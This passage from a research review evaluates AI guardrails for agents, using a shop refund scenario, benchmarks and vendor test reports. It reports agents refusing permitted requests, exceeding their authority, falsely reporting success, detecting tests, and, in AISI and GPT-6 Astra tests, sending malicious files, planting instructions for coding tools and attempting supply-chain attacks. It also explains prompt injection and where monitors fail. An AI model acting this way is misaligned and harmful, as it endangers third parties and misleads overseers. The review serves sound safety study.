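Agents often add documents to a user's message before the model reads it. She et al. tested how this affects guardrails. For each of 6,795 harmful requests, they retrieved five passages from English Wikipedia and gave the guardrails the request with and without them. The passages were harmless and did not make the requests safer, so the guardrails' verdicts should have stayed the same.

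On average, the five guardrails changed their verdicts in 10.9% of cases, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, changing its verdict in 24% of cases, and about nine in ten of its changes were from right to wrong. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, it would miss about 216 that it had caught before and catch about 24 that it had missed.

The researchers then tested the guardrails on 54,179 replies from eight language models. The passages changed 8.4% of the verdicts on average. The replies had no labels, so the researchers read a sample of 150 changed verdicts and found that 64% had gone from right to wrong. A guardrail's stability on requests did not predict its stability on replies. For example, gpt-oss-20B was the second most stable of the five guardrails on requests and the least stable on replies.

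A single passage was enough to cause much of the effect. Relevant passages usually affected the guardrails more than random ones, but random passages had a larger effect on Llama Guard 4 for requests. Longer reasoning and instructions about the added context helped only slightly.

Anthropic's results seem to point the other way, because its testers found fewer serious failures per attempt once the classifier read the request and the reply together. The results probably differ because a request helps to show what a reply means, while an encyclopaedia passage mostly distracts from it. A shop could therefore check the customer's message before the agent adds any documents, and check the documents separately for planted instructions. A reply that depends on the documents would be harder to check separately from them. The size of the effect could also differ for a shop, whose agent reads order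 notes and returns policies instead of Wikipedia.

### Legitimate users

Nurses, biologists and security staff often need to ask about the same things as people who intend harm. A filter can have a low refusal rate across all users and still refuse these groups often. Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, but Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Filters may also refuse harmless requests more often in some dialects than in others.

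*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental-health conversations. Eighteen models refused none. Claude Opus 5 refused ten (1.6%), mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians about their patients. Claude Fable 5 refused three, all about Alzheimer's disease or similar conditions.

Meta's tests on cybersecurity questions show that a model that resists more attacks may also refuse more harmless requests. Against Muse Spark 1.1, 2.8% of the attacks succeeded, and the model refused 5.7% of the harmless requests. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 31.6% and 0.1%. But the trade-off is not fixed, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both failed to resist more attacks than Gemini and refused more harmless requests. False refusals may therefore result from a poor classifier, even when a developer attributes them to the need for safety.

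Some refusals have little to do with how dangerous a request is. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a sure option and a gamble. On one task, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. The older Opus 5 never refused. The safety filter's refusals included no explanation, so the researchers could not find the cause and left Opus 5.5 out of their analysis.

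Defenders of filters can reply that a system can do more than answer or refuse. It can send a doubtful request to a better check, answer only the safe part, pass the request to a less capable model, or ask a person. Anthropic's figures support the first option. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system would have refused 0.05%, so more than 99% of the escalated exchanges would have gone ahead. Refusing everything the probe flagged would have stopped about 110 times as many exchanges.

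There is less evidence for the other options, and they can hide what the user loses. In its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), xAI promises never to "silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models", and says it wants to preserve legitimate uses such as scientific research. A security engineer who gets a vague answer from a weaker model may not realise that a filter intervened, and the exchange would not appear in any count of refusals. Telling the engineer about the change would reduce this problem, but it would also alert an attacker. Partial answers are also hard to count. Meta counts a reply to a harmless request as a false refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot help with that", even when useful advice follows.

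### From error rates to harm

A guardrail prevents harm only if someone would have used the output it blocked. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point defines "uplift" as the extent to which an answer helps someone do something they could not otherwise have done, or could not have done as quickly or reliably. A confident but nonsensical answer about a weapon gives no uplift, although a classifier may be right to flag it under a content policy.

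In a pilot test, Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models. The testers listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and covered 26 sub-categories in this first run, with an average of fewer than four answers per model in each. Each test was a single question, whereas a real plotter could ask follow-up questions or give the whole job to an agent.

The other experiments are also somewhat removed from real harm. AgentHarm's forger is fictional, and Anthropic's attackers were trying to win a bounty. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from real traffic, but it does not distinguish would-be poisoners from chemistry students, and since serious misuse is rare, most of the refusals may well have been false alarms. To estimate the harm prevented, a developer would need to know how many people attempt it, how many of them the guardrail stops, and how many of those needed the model's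 help and do not find another way. These experiments measure only the guardrail's error rates, on cases that researchers or paid attackers chose.

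## Experiments on unintended actions

To test for unintended actions, researchers have to compare what the agent did with what the person in charge asked for and allowed, rather than with a list of hazards. Five kinds of unintended behaviour are definite enough to score this way.

| Kind | At the shop | What the tester compares |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | A customer has two open orders and the agent refunds the wrong one | The result with what the customer asked for |
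| Action beyond authority | The agent refunds £600 without asking the manager | Each tool call with a list of permissions |
| Harmful side effect | The agent refunds the kettle but also cancels the rest of the order | Everything the task should have left alone, before and after |
| Irreversible step without confirmation | The agent closes the customer's account before she agrees | The time of her agreement with the time of the call |
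| False report | The agent tells her the money is on its way, although the payment failed | The agent's message with the payment record |

One run can involve several kinds. In the washing-machine case, the agent went beyond its authority and then gave the manager a false report.

A tester who reads only the agent's last message will miss a false report of success. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring evidence, such as a passing test, before accepting a task as complete. Only two of the 12 agent systems it examined documented such a requirement. The researchers also collected 31 uncontested cases in which an agent or model claimed success although the work was broken, incomplete, invented or harmful. These cases show that the problem exists but not how common it is, since the researchers went looking for failures.

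### Why a text classifier misses them

The instruction "refund £40 to this customer" contains nothing offensive or dangerous. The refund is correct if the customer returned a £40 kettle, but wrong if the shop has already refunded her. A classifier whose only input is the instruction cannot distinguish between these cases.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) presents 300 test cases, each intended to be hard to tell from a case with the opposite answer. For example, deleting a folder of downloaded software packages is routine because the agent can download them again, but the same command aimed at the whole disk destroys everything on it. Uploading a file to an outside address could be an ordinary backup or a leak of customer data, depending on what the file contains.

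In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared their own guardrail with Llama Guard 4, Meta's content classifier, by running it on records of agents' actions. On tasks where the risk builds up gradually, Llama Guard 4 did worse than chance, flagging 41% of the unsafe runs and 78% of the safe ones. On another set, it flagged no safe runs but only 16% of the unsafe ones. It did best on a set with planted instructions, where it flagged 67% of the unsafe runs and 6% of the safe ones. These results are a reason not to rely on a content classifier to detect unsafe actions, but Meta designed Llama Guard 4 for content, and they are not evidence that it classifies content badly.

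Yang got a similar result with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which flagged 96% of the safe actions. He attributes this to the toolkit being designed to moderate chatbots. However, DeepSeek-V3, the language model behind it, flagged only 7.5% of the same actions when he prompted it directly to judge them, so the way he set up the toolkit may be partly responsible.

### Early tests and unwritten rules

ToolEmu, an early test by Ruan and colleagues, uses a language model to simulate an agent's tools, which avoids the risk of testing dangerous actions on real systems. The agent can appear to delete a file or send money without any real effect, but a simulated payment system may respond in ways that no real one would.

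Agent-SafetyBench tested 16 agents on a larger scale, with 2,000 cases. None had a safety score above 60%, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey that rates the benchmark among the more reliable studies in its field. A shop can't tell from a single safety score how often its agent would exceed a refund limit, and developers have since released much more capable models.

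In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 tests of agents' safety and security and found that 61% give the agent no safety instructions. Another 24% give only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term. Only seven state rules that someone could check against a record of the agent's actions.

The researchers tried to reconstruct the missing rules from the answers the tests expected, but some of those answers conflicted. One test expects a business agent to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead qualifies, but to answer an almost identical question. Another test counts an agent as unsafe if it follows instructions too rigidly and misses what the user meant. Hong and colleagues object that, for medical records, following the exact instruction may be safer than guessing. If a test's designers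 never wrote down what they wanted, a low score may reflect a disagreement between them and the agent's owner.

### Agents tested without guardrails

Hong and colleagues then used three tests with written rules, which they put in the agent's instructions but did not enforce. One test had 50 tasks for an airline's customer-service agent, another had 100 for a voice assistant in a car, and the third had 300 for an assistant that handles medical records.

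On the airline tasks, GPT-4o broke at least one checkable rule in 52% of runs and the newer GPT-5 in 20%. GPT-5 also broke rules in 21% of the car tasks and 23% of the medical ones. When a simulated user tried to persuade it to break a rule, the medical figure rose to 62%. On the ordinary medical tasks, the figure rose from 23% to 39% when GPT-5 had two general-purpose web tools instead of eight specific ones.

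These rates may be somewhat too high. A run counted as unsafe if the agent could not supply a fact needed for the check, such as the customer's identity, even if the action was proper. Also, a language model wrote the medical rules, and a hospital might have chosen different ones.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven more recent models in 122 runs of cyber-security challenges. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations. They sent people malicious files, planted hidden instructions for AI coding tools, and left behind accounts that later agents could reuse.

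Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The other five models took none, so the rate for Mythos 5 alone was almost certainly higher than the overall rate of 8% of runs.

The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to passages from the institute's technical report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The institute is unsure how far the model recognised that its targets were real. The danger to others would have been the same whether the model misread its instructions by taking the targets for part of the exercise or knowingly went beyond those instructions.

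AISI's second test was a full simulation, so no real organisation was at risk. It gave agents the chance to carry out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against targets outside the task. The developer's cyber classifiers were again off. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in independent evaluations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks against open-source maintainers and created fake identities. Confusion about the limits of the task cannot fully explain this, because Astra still went out of scope in a minority of cases when the task stated the scope explicitly, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

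OpenAI's own test was more reassuring about Astra. The company gave Astra and Sol difficult or impossible tasks, modelled on the Hugging Face breach, and counted how often they went beyond the authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rate of 48% for Sol without its production safeguards and 0% for Astra.

Both results could be correct. The tasks were different, and a developer can more easily train a model to behave well on the sort of test the developer designed. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on OpenAI's evaluation, adds that Astra is good at detecting tests, which makes a score of zero less reassuring. A buyer who saw only OpenAI's figure would be too confident that Astra stays within its limits.

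Astra also seems less likely than Sol to give false reports. Socket cites OpenAI's finding that Sol was roughly three times as likely as Astra to misrepresent its own capabilities. Futurum Group reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Astra falsified much less data than Sol.

Tests without guardrails show what a model may do when nothing outside it intervenes, which is the behaviour a guardrail would have to stop. They do not show how often this happens in ordinary use, since both AISI tests involved cyber-attacks and an agent that handles refunds rarely gets a comparable opportunity. They also do not prove that the missing classifiers would have helped, because developers built those classifiers to prevent misuse, while these agents had a legitimate task and went after the wrong targets. A rule that let the agents connect only to the machines in the exercise would more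 likely have prevented the actions on the live internet. To measure what a guardrail adds, researchers have to run the same tasks with and without it.

### A fixed rule in code

Suppose the shop's agent misreads the price of the £40 kettle and proposes a £400 refund. With a fixed rule, which Hong and colleagues call a symbolic guardrail, the payment tool requires the customer's identity as well as the order number and the amount. Before any money moves, ordinary code looks up the order and checks that it belongs to this customer and that the refund, added to any earlier ones, does not exceed the price. The £400 exceeds the price, so the code refuses the payment and returns an error identifying the broken rule. The agent reads the error, rechecks the order and proposes £40, which passes.

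The ownership check copies one the researchers added to an airline's cancellation tool. They also used simple methods such as requiring the user to press a button before a cancellation, or displaying a fixed confirmation instead of one the model writes. They judged that code could enforce 93 (74%) of the 126 relevant requirements in their three tests. Only five of the 93 needed anything more complicated than these checks, such as tracking where a piece of information came from.

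With the guardrails on, no run broke a rule that the code enforced. This follows from the design, because the researchers used the same code to count violations and to block them. If they had written a rule wrongly, the experiment would not have revealed it.

The effect on ordinary work is more informative. GPT-5 completed 72% of the car tasks with the guardrails and 59% without them. On the medical tasks it completed 67% with them and 59% without, though it reached 64% with the general-purpose tools and no guardrails. On the airline tasks it rose from 68% to 70%, a difference of one task. GPT-4o completed six more airline tasks with the guardrails, but that could be chance. Hong and colleagues think the error messages explain the gains, since an agent that learns why its action failed can try a better one. They consider the overhead of the checks low but give no timings.

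Dantas and colleagues' survey describes a study with a much worse outcome, in which a guardrail blocked 94% of unsafe actions by customer-service agents, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the guardrail stopped one unsafe action, the agents found another. The survey cautions that this finding rests on one study. Hong and colleagues used a later version of the same family of tests and did not find such a poor result, perhaps because their rules blocked every violation they covered and told the agent what was wrong. Nobody has yet tested the two guardrails on the same agents. Until someone does, a shop should count the refunds that are both permitted and correct, as well as the bad ones it blocks.

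### A model that judges the action

A judge model can consider things the shop has no rule for. The software pauses the refund and sends the judge the customer's message, the shop's policy, the order record and the proposed payment. The judge returns a verdict with a reason, and the software pays the refund, refuses it or refers it to a person. A good judge would flag £400 as too much for a kettle. It might also flag that the customer had asked for a replacement, in which case even a £40 refund would be wrong. But the judge can misread the price just as the agent did, and a customer's convincing story may mislead both.

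AgentTrust is designed for agents that run commands on computers. It combines a judge with 170 fixed rules and relies mostly on the rules. Yang tested the rules alone, DeepSeek-V3 alone as a judge, and a combination in which DeepSeek-V3 reviewed everything the rules had not blocked. The table gives his results on the 300 cases, of which 129 were dangerous, 133 were safe, and 38 called only for a warning.

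| Set-up | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions flagged | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 5.4% | 2.3% | 1.7 milliseconds |
| Judge alone | 2.3% | 7.5% | 1.3 seconds |
| Rules and judge | 0.8% | 9.0% | 1.5 seconds |

Adding the judge to the rules caught six more dangerous actions but also flagged nine more safe ones. On a second set of 630 cases, it caught 21 more dangerous actions and flagged five more safe ones. The typical delay on that set was 9 milliseconds because the rules blocked most cases immediately, but an action that went to the judge took about 1.6 seconds.

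In Yang's own figures, the judge alone missed fewer dangerous actions than AgentTrust's rules on both sets, although he claims that the rules beat the judge on every measure. Whether the rules or the combination is preferable depends on how much harm a missed action would do. A delay of 1.5 seconds would probably be acceptable before a payment in a shop, but not before each of the hundred small steps in a programming task.

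Yang, an independent researcher, wrote the system and labelled the smaller set himself. When the larger set exposed missing rules, he added them and tested on the same cases, so the results are little help in judging how the rules would handle new kinds of danger. He gives the accuracy of the rules on the larger set as 96.7% in one place and 95.4% in another. He did not measure whether agents could still finish their tasks. A component for detecting dangerous sequences of actions made no difference to the results, because every case consisted of a single action.

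Judges may also have less evidence to read, because Astra's reasoning is shorter and more compressed than Sol's, according to Futurum Group. A judge that relies on the agent's stated reasons would be affected more than one that compares the payment with the order.

### A forecast of the trajectory

DreamGuard estimates where a task is heading, for example when the agent is about to send the second of three £200 payments for a £600 washing machine.

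1. The guardrail has kept a numerical summary of the task so far. The summary stays the same size however long the task becomes, so the guardrail never has to reread the whole record.
2. It predicts what the summary would be after the second payment.
3. From this prediction it calculates two scores, one for harm from this payment and one for harm that the steps so far are leading towards.
4. It averages the second score over recent steps, so that a steady drift counts for more than one odd step, and combines the result with the first score.
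5. If the immediate risk is high enough, it blocks the payment. If only the combined risk is high, it holds the payment, and otherwise it lets the agent continue.

No one has to write a rule about split payments, but the guardrail can recognise the pattern only if its training included something similar. Lin and colleagues trained it on tasks in which they knew the first harmful step. They gave that step a target score of 1 and also gave scores to the three steps before it:

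target = e^(−(d − 1)/1.5)

Here d is the number of steps remaining before the harm. The target is 1 for the step immediately before the harm, about 0.51 one step earlier, and 0.26 two steps earlier, so the model learns to raise its estimate as the harm approaches.

There is no such warning when the agent misreads the price of a kettle. It looks up the order and the policy correctly, and the only bad step is the payment. The guardrail would have to detect one extra zero, which a general summary of the task could easily omit.

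In a test on a live agent running GPT-5.1, with 48 unsafe tasks and 52 harmless ones, DreamGuard raised the number of unsafe tasks that ended safely from 9 to 35. The number of harmless tasks completed fell from 49 to 47. The next-best guardrail kept 32 unsafe tasks safe, with the same drop in harmless tasks completed. DreamGuard took about 25 milliseconds per check on a powerful graphics processor, while two guardrails that reason with language models took more than five seconds.

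DreamGuard's false-alarm rate varied widely between tests. On held-out tasks from the collection it was trained on, it caught 96% of unsafe runs and wrongly stopped 4% of safe ones. With the same thresholds, it wrongly stopped 29% of safe runs on a test with planted instructions. A shop would have to recalibrate DreamGuard on its own refunds before trusting either figure.

It is also hard to say exactly when a task turns harmful. Two people who labelled the records agreed on the first harmful step in 80% to 88% of cases, depending on the collection. On its home collection, DreamGuard usually intervened three or four steps before that point. Stopping early is useful if the task really was heading for harm, but a customer whose refund is stopped while the agent is looking up her order may not understand why.

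The makers of each system produced all of the following results on tests they chose or wrote, so the rows are not a ranking.

| Guardrail | Harm stopped | Effect on harmless work | Delay per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic guardrails (Hong and colleagues) | Every violation of the coded rules, by design | Completion the same or higher | No figures |
| AgentTrust, rules alone (Yang) | 94.6% of dangerous actions | 2.3% of safe actions flagged | 1.7 milliseconds |
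| AgentTrust, rules and judge (Yang) | 99.2% of dangerous actions | 9.0% of safe actions flagged | 1.5 seconds |
| DreamGuard (Lin and colleagues) | Unsafe tasks ending safely rose from 19% to 73% | Harmless tasks completed fell from 94% to 90% | 25 milliseconds |

### How far a rule's guarantee reaches

Hong and colleagues argue that only fixed rules can guarantee that an agent will never take a particular action, and for a narrow class of actions they are right. A model that judges correctly 99.9% of the time cannot guarantee that a shop will never refund £400 for a £40 kettle, but a correctly written check on every refund can, whatever the customer writes.

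The guarantee covers only requirements that someone was able to specify. The 33 requirements that Hong and colleagues could not enforce included keeping a neutral tone, not inventing facts, and collecting information in a set order. Others needed common sense, such as the rule that an airline's agent may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it. Code cannot reliably decide what counts as asking. The researchers suggest a stricter substitute that blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce that perfectly, but the rule would also block compensation for a passenger who writes "I want something for the night I spent at the airport".

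Writing the rules can introduce errors. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, language models translated ordinary instructions into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 25% to 34% of the time. Code would enforce a mistranslated rule without exception. Some rules also need expert knowledge. Hong and colleagues left out ten enforceable medical requirements because they had no specialist to list facts such as the proper dosage units for each drug.

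A rule also depends on what the system can observe. The ownership check compares the customer's identity with the name on the order, but in the airline experiment the agent supplied the customer's identity. An agent that had been fooled, or that was trying to make its call succeed, could copy the owner's name from the order and pass the check. The shop should take the identity from the customer's login instead.

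The guarantee also fails if the agent can cause the same loss another way. An agent that cannot refund £400 might issue a £400 voucher through a different tool. Dantas and colleagues find that guarantees from runtime checks cover only single steps or short sequences. The shop's limit on the total for each order also covers split payments, but an agent could still spread a refund over two orders unless the check adds up refunds across orders.

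Of the five kinds of unintended behaviour, an irreversible step without confirmation suits a fixed rule best, because code can block an account closure until the customer has pressed a button. Code can also prevent some false reports by writing the refund confirmation from the payment record. A misread instruction is much harder to catch with code. If the customer has two £40 orders and the agent refunds the wrong one, the refund still passes the checks on owner, amount and limit. A judge that reads her message might notice the mistake. The shop could therefore enforce the owner and amount in code, and use the slower judge only to check whether this was the refund she wanted.

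## Tests of accuracy, privacy, security, fairness and cost

A shop can check a refund's owner and amount because both are on record before it pays, and because each refund is right or wrong independently of the others. Not all of the other external qualities in the guardrail review can be checked this way. A reply may be false even though it matches its sources, and a bank can follow its policy with every applicant and still favour one group.

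### Accuracy

Suppose the shop's policy page gives customers 30 days to return a kettle, and the agent tells a customer that she has 30 days and that the shop will pay the postage. An accuracy check can split the reply into two claims and look for each on the policy page. It finds the 30-day limit but nothing about paying postage, so it can delete the postage claim or send the reply back to the model.

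Suppose the shop cut the period to 14 days last month but forgot to update the page. The check will still pass a reply that says 30 days, because the page supports it. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of agents that answer questions for businesses, distinguishes faithfulness, where the evidence available to the model supports its claims, from correctness, where the reply contains the expected answer. Testers can measure correctness because they wrote the expected answers in advance. A runtime check usually has no expected answer to compare with, so it mostly measures faithfulness.

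*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) tested a hallucination check on 2,700 replies in which people had marked every unsupported passage. In the first stage, a fine-tuned language model read each reply with its source and flagged it or let it through.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with unsupported content | 740 | 203 |
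| Replies without it | 176 | 1,581 |

The best of five training runs produced a detector with a miss rate of about 22% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Another run produced a detector that gave no usable output.

In the second stage, software split the flagged replies into single claims, and another language model estimated whether the source supported each one. The model caught 86% of the unsupported claims that the researchers could match to the human marks, but people had not marked 60% of the claims it flagged. The researchers then tried deleting the flagged claims, replacing them with text from the source, and rewriting them. Deletion removed the most unsupported content but kept only 64% of the text, while rewriting kept 80%. In one reply, a single claim combined an invented arrest date with a correct statement that a woman could face 15 years in prison, and deletion removed both. The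 repairs also altered more than four in five of the 176 wrongly flagged replies.

It is uncertain how much the repairs helped. Three language models judged whether the flagged replies had unsupported content. Depending on the model, about 54% to 95% of those replies still had some after deletion. Before the repairs, the share was above 90% according to all three models, but 81% according to the human marks.

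A larger study, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), collected the AI summaries that appeared above Google's search results over 40 days and split them into 98,020 claims to check against the cited pages. The pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and another 7.0% did not appear in the page text that the researchers could retrieve. A source's credibility had little to do with whether the summary represented it accurately. A claim that matches its cited page may therefore still come from a poor source, and switching to better sources would not by itself make the summaries more faithful.

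Some errors are partly supported by a source. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) describes claims that appear in a source but have lost an important qualifier. If the policy page offers free returns "for faulty items" and the agent promises free returns, a yes-or-no check might accept the reply. The study therefore uses a five-level scale, and it separately scores whether the source suited the question. The remedy for the outdated policy page is for someone at the shop to keep it up to date.

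### Privacy

Removing identifiers, such as the card number in a complaint, works when nobody further along needs them. It works badly for the customer's address, because the courier needs it but the kettle's manufacturer does not. Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity holds that privacy depends on whether a flow of information suits its setting. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions for sharing it. On this view, the shop may let its agent read an order record but forbid it to pass the record to another company's tool. A check would have to determine whether this recipient should get this fact for this purpose.

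Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 agents on 117 everyday tasks that they built in a simulated set of personal apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. For each task, they listed the facts that the agent's message had to include and those it had to leave out. On average, the agents leaked at least one forbidden fact in 67.9% of tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro included every required fact in 96.6% of tasks but leaked in 98.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 included every required fact in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. An employer who chose an agent on task completion alone could therefore choose one of the leakiest.

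The researchers searched for tasks on which other agents had leaked, so the rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary use. Some of the labels are also debatable. In one run, a user asked the agent to send Nora the remaining items on a to-do list, and the agent sent all twelve, including ones about a vet and a dry cleaner. The test counts four of the items as leaks, but none of the twelve had been completed, so the user arguably asked for the whole list. Goel and Gurevych accept that privacy norms vary between cultures and organisations.

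They also compared remedies on three of the agents. One was an outside filter, a separate model that removed unsuitable items from each message before the agent sent it. The others instructed the agent itself, for example to state, before writing anything, who the recipient was and what that person may properly know.

| Remedy | Tasks with a leak | Tasks with all the necessary facts |
|---|---|---|
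| None | 37.7% | 63% |
| Outside filter | 10.2% | 22.5% |
| Instructions to the agent (three versions) | 12.5–15.4% | 79–86% |

The filter leaked the least, but it made most messages useless because it was not given the task and deleted facts that the recipient needed. It also added one model call to every message. This result applies to filters that lack context, and a filter that received the user's request might do much better. The instructions did well on both leakage and usefulness, but they are not an independent layer because they rely on the same model to follow them.

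Better instructions may also help less when someone is actively questioning the agent. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) had language models play two people in conversation, one holding private information and the other seeking it. The holders shared it with people entitled to it, but also with people who were not.

Another remedy is to give the agent only the data its task requires, so that it cannot leak the rest. *Loyal Agents* (2026) traces this approach to a 2024 system called AirGapAgent. However, *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that information is often too entangled to separate strictly. At the shop, one order record might hold the customer's address, the purchase and a note that the customer has been in hospital.

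### Security

Planted instructions can affect an agent because a language model receives instructions and data as text in the same input. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as blurring the boundary between data and instructions. A chatbot may give a misleading answer as a result, but an agent with tools can act on the planted text.

A text screen reads incoming material and estimates whether it contains a planted instruction, which it has to recognise however the attacker words it. A permission limits the agent's actions regardless of how the instruction is worded. If the shop's payment service lets the agent refund only the logged-in customer's order, and only up to its price, a planted request for a larger refund fails even when the text screen misses it and the agent obeys. Qi and colleagues recommend giving each tool the least access it needs,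 limiting what its credentials can unlock, and running tools in an isolated environment.

The fixed rules that Hong and colleagues tested blocked every violation the rules covered, but their design guaranteed this result. The case for permissions over text screening therefore depends more on how each method works than on a trial of both against the same attacks.

Permissions don't stop every attack. A planted instruction could make the agent refund a working £40 kettle, which is within its limits, or give a customer false advice, which needs no permission. Text screening is still useful in these cases. Narrow permissions are also much easier to write for a shop's agent, which needs four or five tools, than for a general assistant that controls a whole computer.

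### Fairness across many decisions

Suppose a bank uses an agent to decide on small loans, and eight people apply. The bank's policy is to approve applicants with credit scores of 700 or more, refuse those with scores below 600, and decide the rest on any relevant fact in the file.

| Applicant | Group | Score | Decision | Reason on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 720 | Approved | Score of 700 or more |
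| 2 | A | 660 | Approved | Steady job |
| 3 | A | 640 | Approved | Little existing debt |
| 4 | A | 580 | Refused | Score below 600 |
| 5 | B | 720 | Approved | Score of 700 or more |
| 6 | B | 660 | Refused | Small savings |
| 7 | B | 640 | Refused | Recent change of address |
| 8 | B | 580 | Refused | Score below 600 |

The bank approved three of the four applicants in group A and one of the four in group B, although the two groups had the same scores. Every decision followed the policy, and a reviewer who read any one file would find an acceptable reason for it. The difference in approvals came from which details the agent considered in the middle cases, and a reviewer can see it only by comparing the files.

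With eight applicants, the difference could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between approval rates of 75% and 70%, the bank would need about 1,250 applicants in each group. A guardrail could keep running totals, but by the time it raised an alarm, the bank would have refused hundreds of people, and someone would have to reopen their cases.

A useful check on a single case is for the software to resubmit the application with only the applicant's name changed, and flag it if the decision changes. This would catch an agent that reacts to names but miss one that reacts to postcodes or schools, which often reveal the same information. It would also raise false alarms if the model's answers vary from run to run. No published trial seems to have shown a runtime guardrail reducing this kind of unequal treatment in an agent's decisions.

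### Unequal errors in content filters

Guardrails can themselves be unfair if they make more mistakes with some people's language than with others'. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters that screen requests to image generators. A language model rewrote 4,616 Standard American English prompts, some harmful and some harmless, in five other dialects of English. One open-source filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in the standard version, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. A harmless request for a photograph of an unmade bed scored 0.07 in the standard version and 0.69 in African American English, above the 0.5 threshold.

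The pattern varied by dialect and by filter. The same filter flagged fewer harmless prompts in Jamaican English than in the standard version, and its rate for Indian English was almost unchanged. OpenAI's moderation service missed more harmful prompts in Jamaican English, catching 25.4% of them compared with 30.0% in the standard version. Random typing errors that altered the text to a similar degree did not explain the differences, so the filters seem to react to the dialects themselves. A model wrote the dialect versions, so they may differ from what real speakers would type, although translating them back suggested that they had kept their meaning.

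Differences between languages can be larger. *SEALGuard* (Shan, Yang et al., 2025) found that Llama Guard caught 59% of unsafe prompts in English but 50% in Southeast Asian languages, while the rate for OpenAI's service fell from 60% to 29%. A shop in Manila that relied on the English figure would overestimate how well the filter protected its customers.

The subject of a sentence, as well as its dialect, can affect whether a guardrail flags it. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guardrail models on sentences from the web that older word filters had already flagged. Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender, and the other two models showed similar gaps. These gaps alone don't prove bias, because more of the sentences mentioning transgender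 people might really have been abusive. But two annotators who read a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged.

Part of the bias comes from the people who label training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues, in which models trained on common hate-speech collections were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect.

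Overall accuracy is not enough to choose a filter by, because filters make different kinds of errors. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared moderation models on the same balanced set of harmful and harmless items. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. Llama flagged a person's harmless description of themselves, and OLMo passed a statement that excluded a group without using a slur. Both errors could harm the same minority, since one filter could block its posts and the other could let through abuse against it.

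Retraining can help a lot. Kim and colleagues removed most of the gap in one filter by training it on equal numbers of examples from each dialect. Shan and colleagues trained a guardrail on ten languages, and it caught 97% of the unsafe prompts in their own test set. The shop probably cannot retrain its supplier's filter, but it can ask for error rates by language and test the filter on a sample of its customers' messages.

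### Intellectual property

An output check can compare a reply with a collection of protected texts and block long matching passages. It usually cannot tell whether the user has a licence, whether the law allows the quotation, or whether the developer had the right to train on the text. The watermarks and labels described in the guardrail review help an owner trace a copy after the system has released it.

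Some guardrails already check for intellectual-property infringement. In a study by Stranisci and colleagues, Llama Guard checked 257,210 web sentences that the older filters had passed, and 34.7% of its flags were for intellectual property. This figure doesn't show how many of those flags were correct, and a single sentence rarely contains enough information to decide who owns it. Most protection against infringement has to come from contracts, licences and a complaints process.

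### Cost and performance

Software enforces a spending limit by adding up, before each step, what the task has used so far. It stops the agent, or asks a person, if the next step would exceed the limit. Qi and colleagues list four things a budget can restrict: tokens (the pieces of text by which suppliers charge), time, money and energy. Loop detection compares recent steps. If the shop's agent has looked up the same order three times and received the same answer each time, the software can end the task or pass it to staff.

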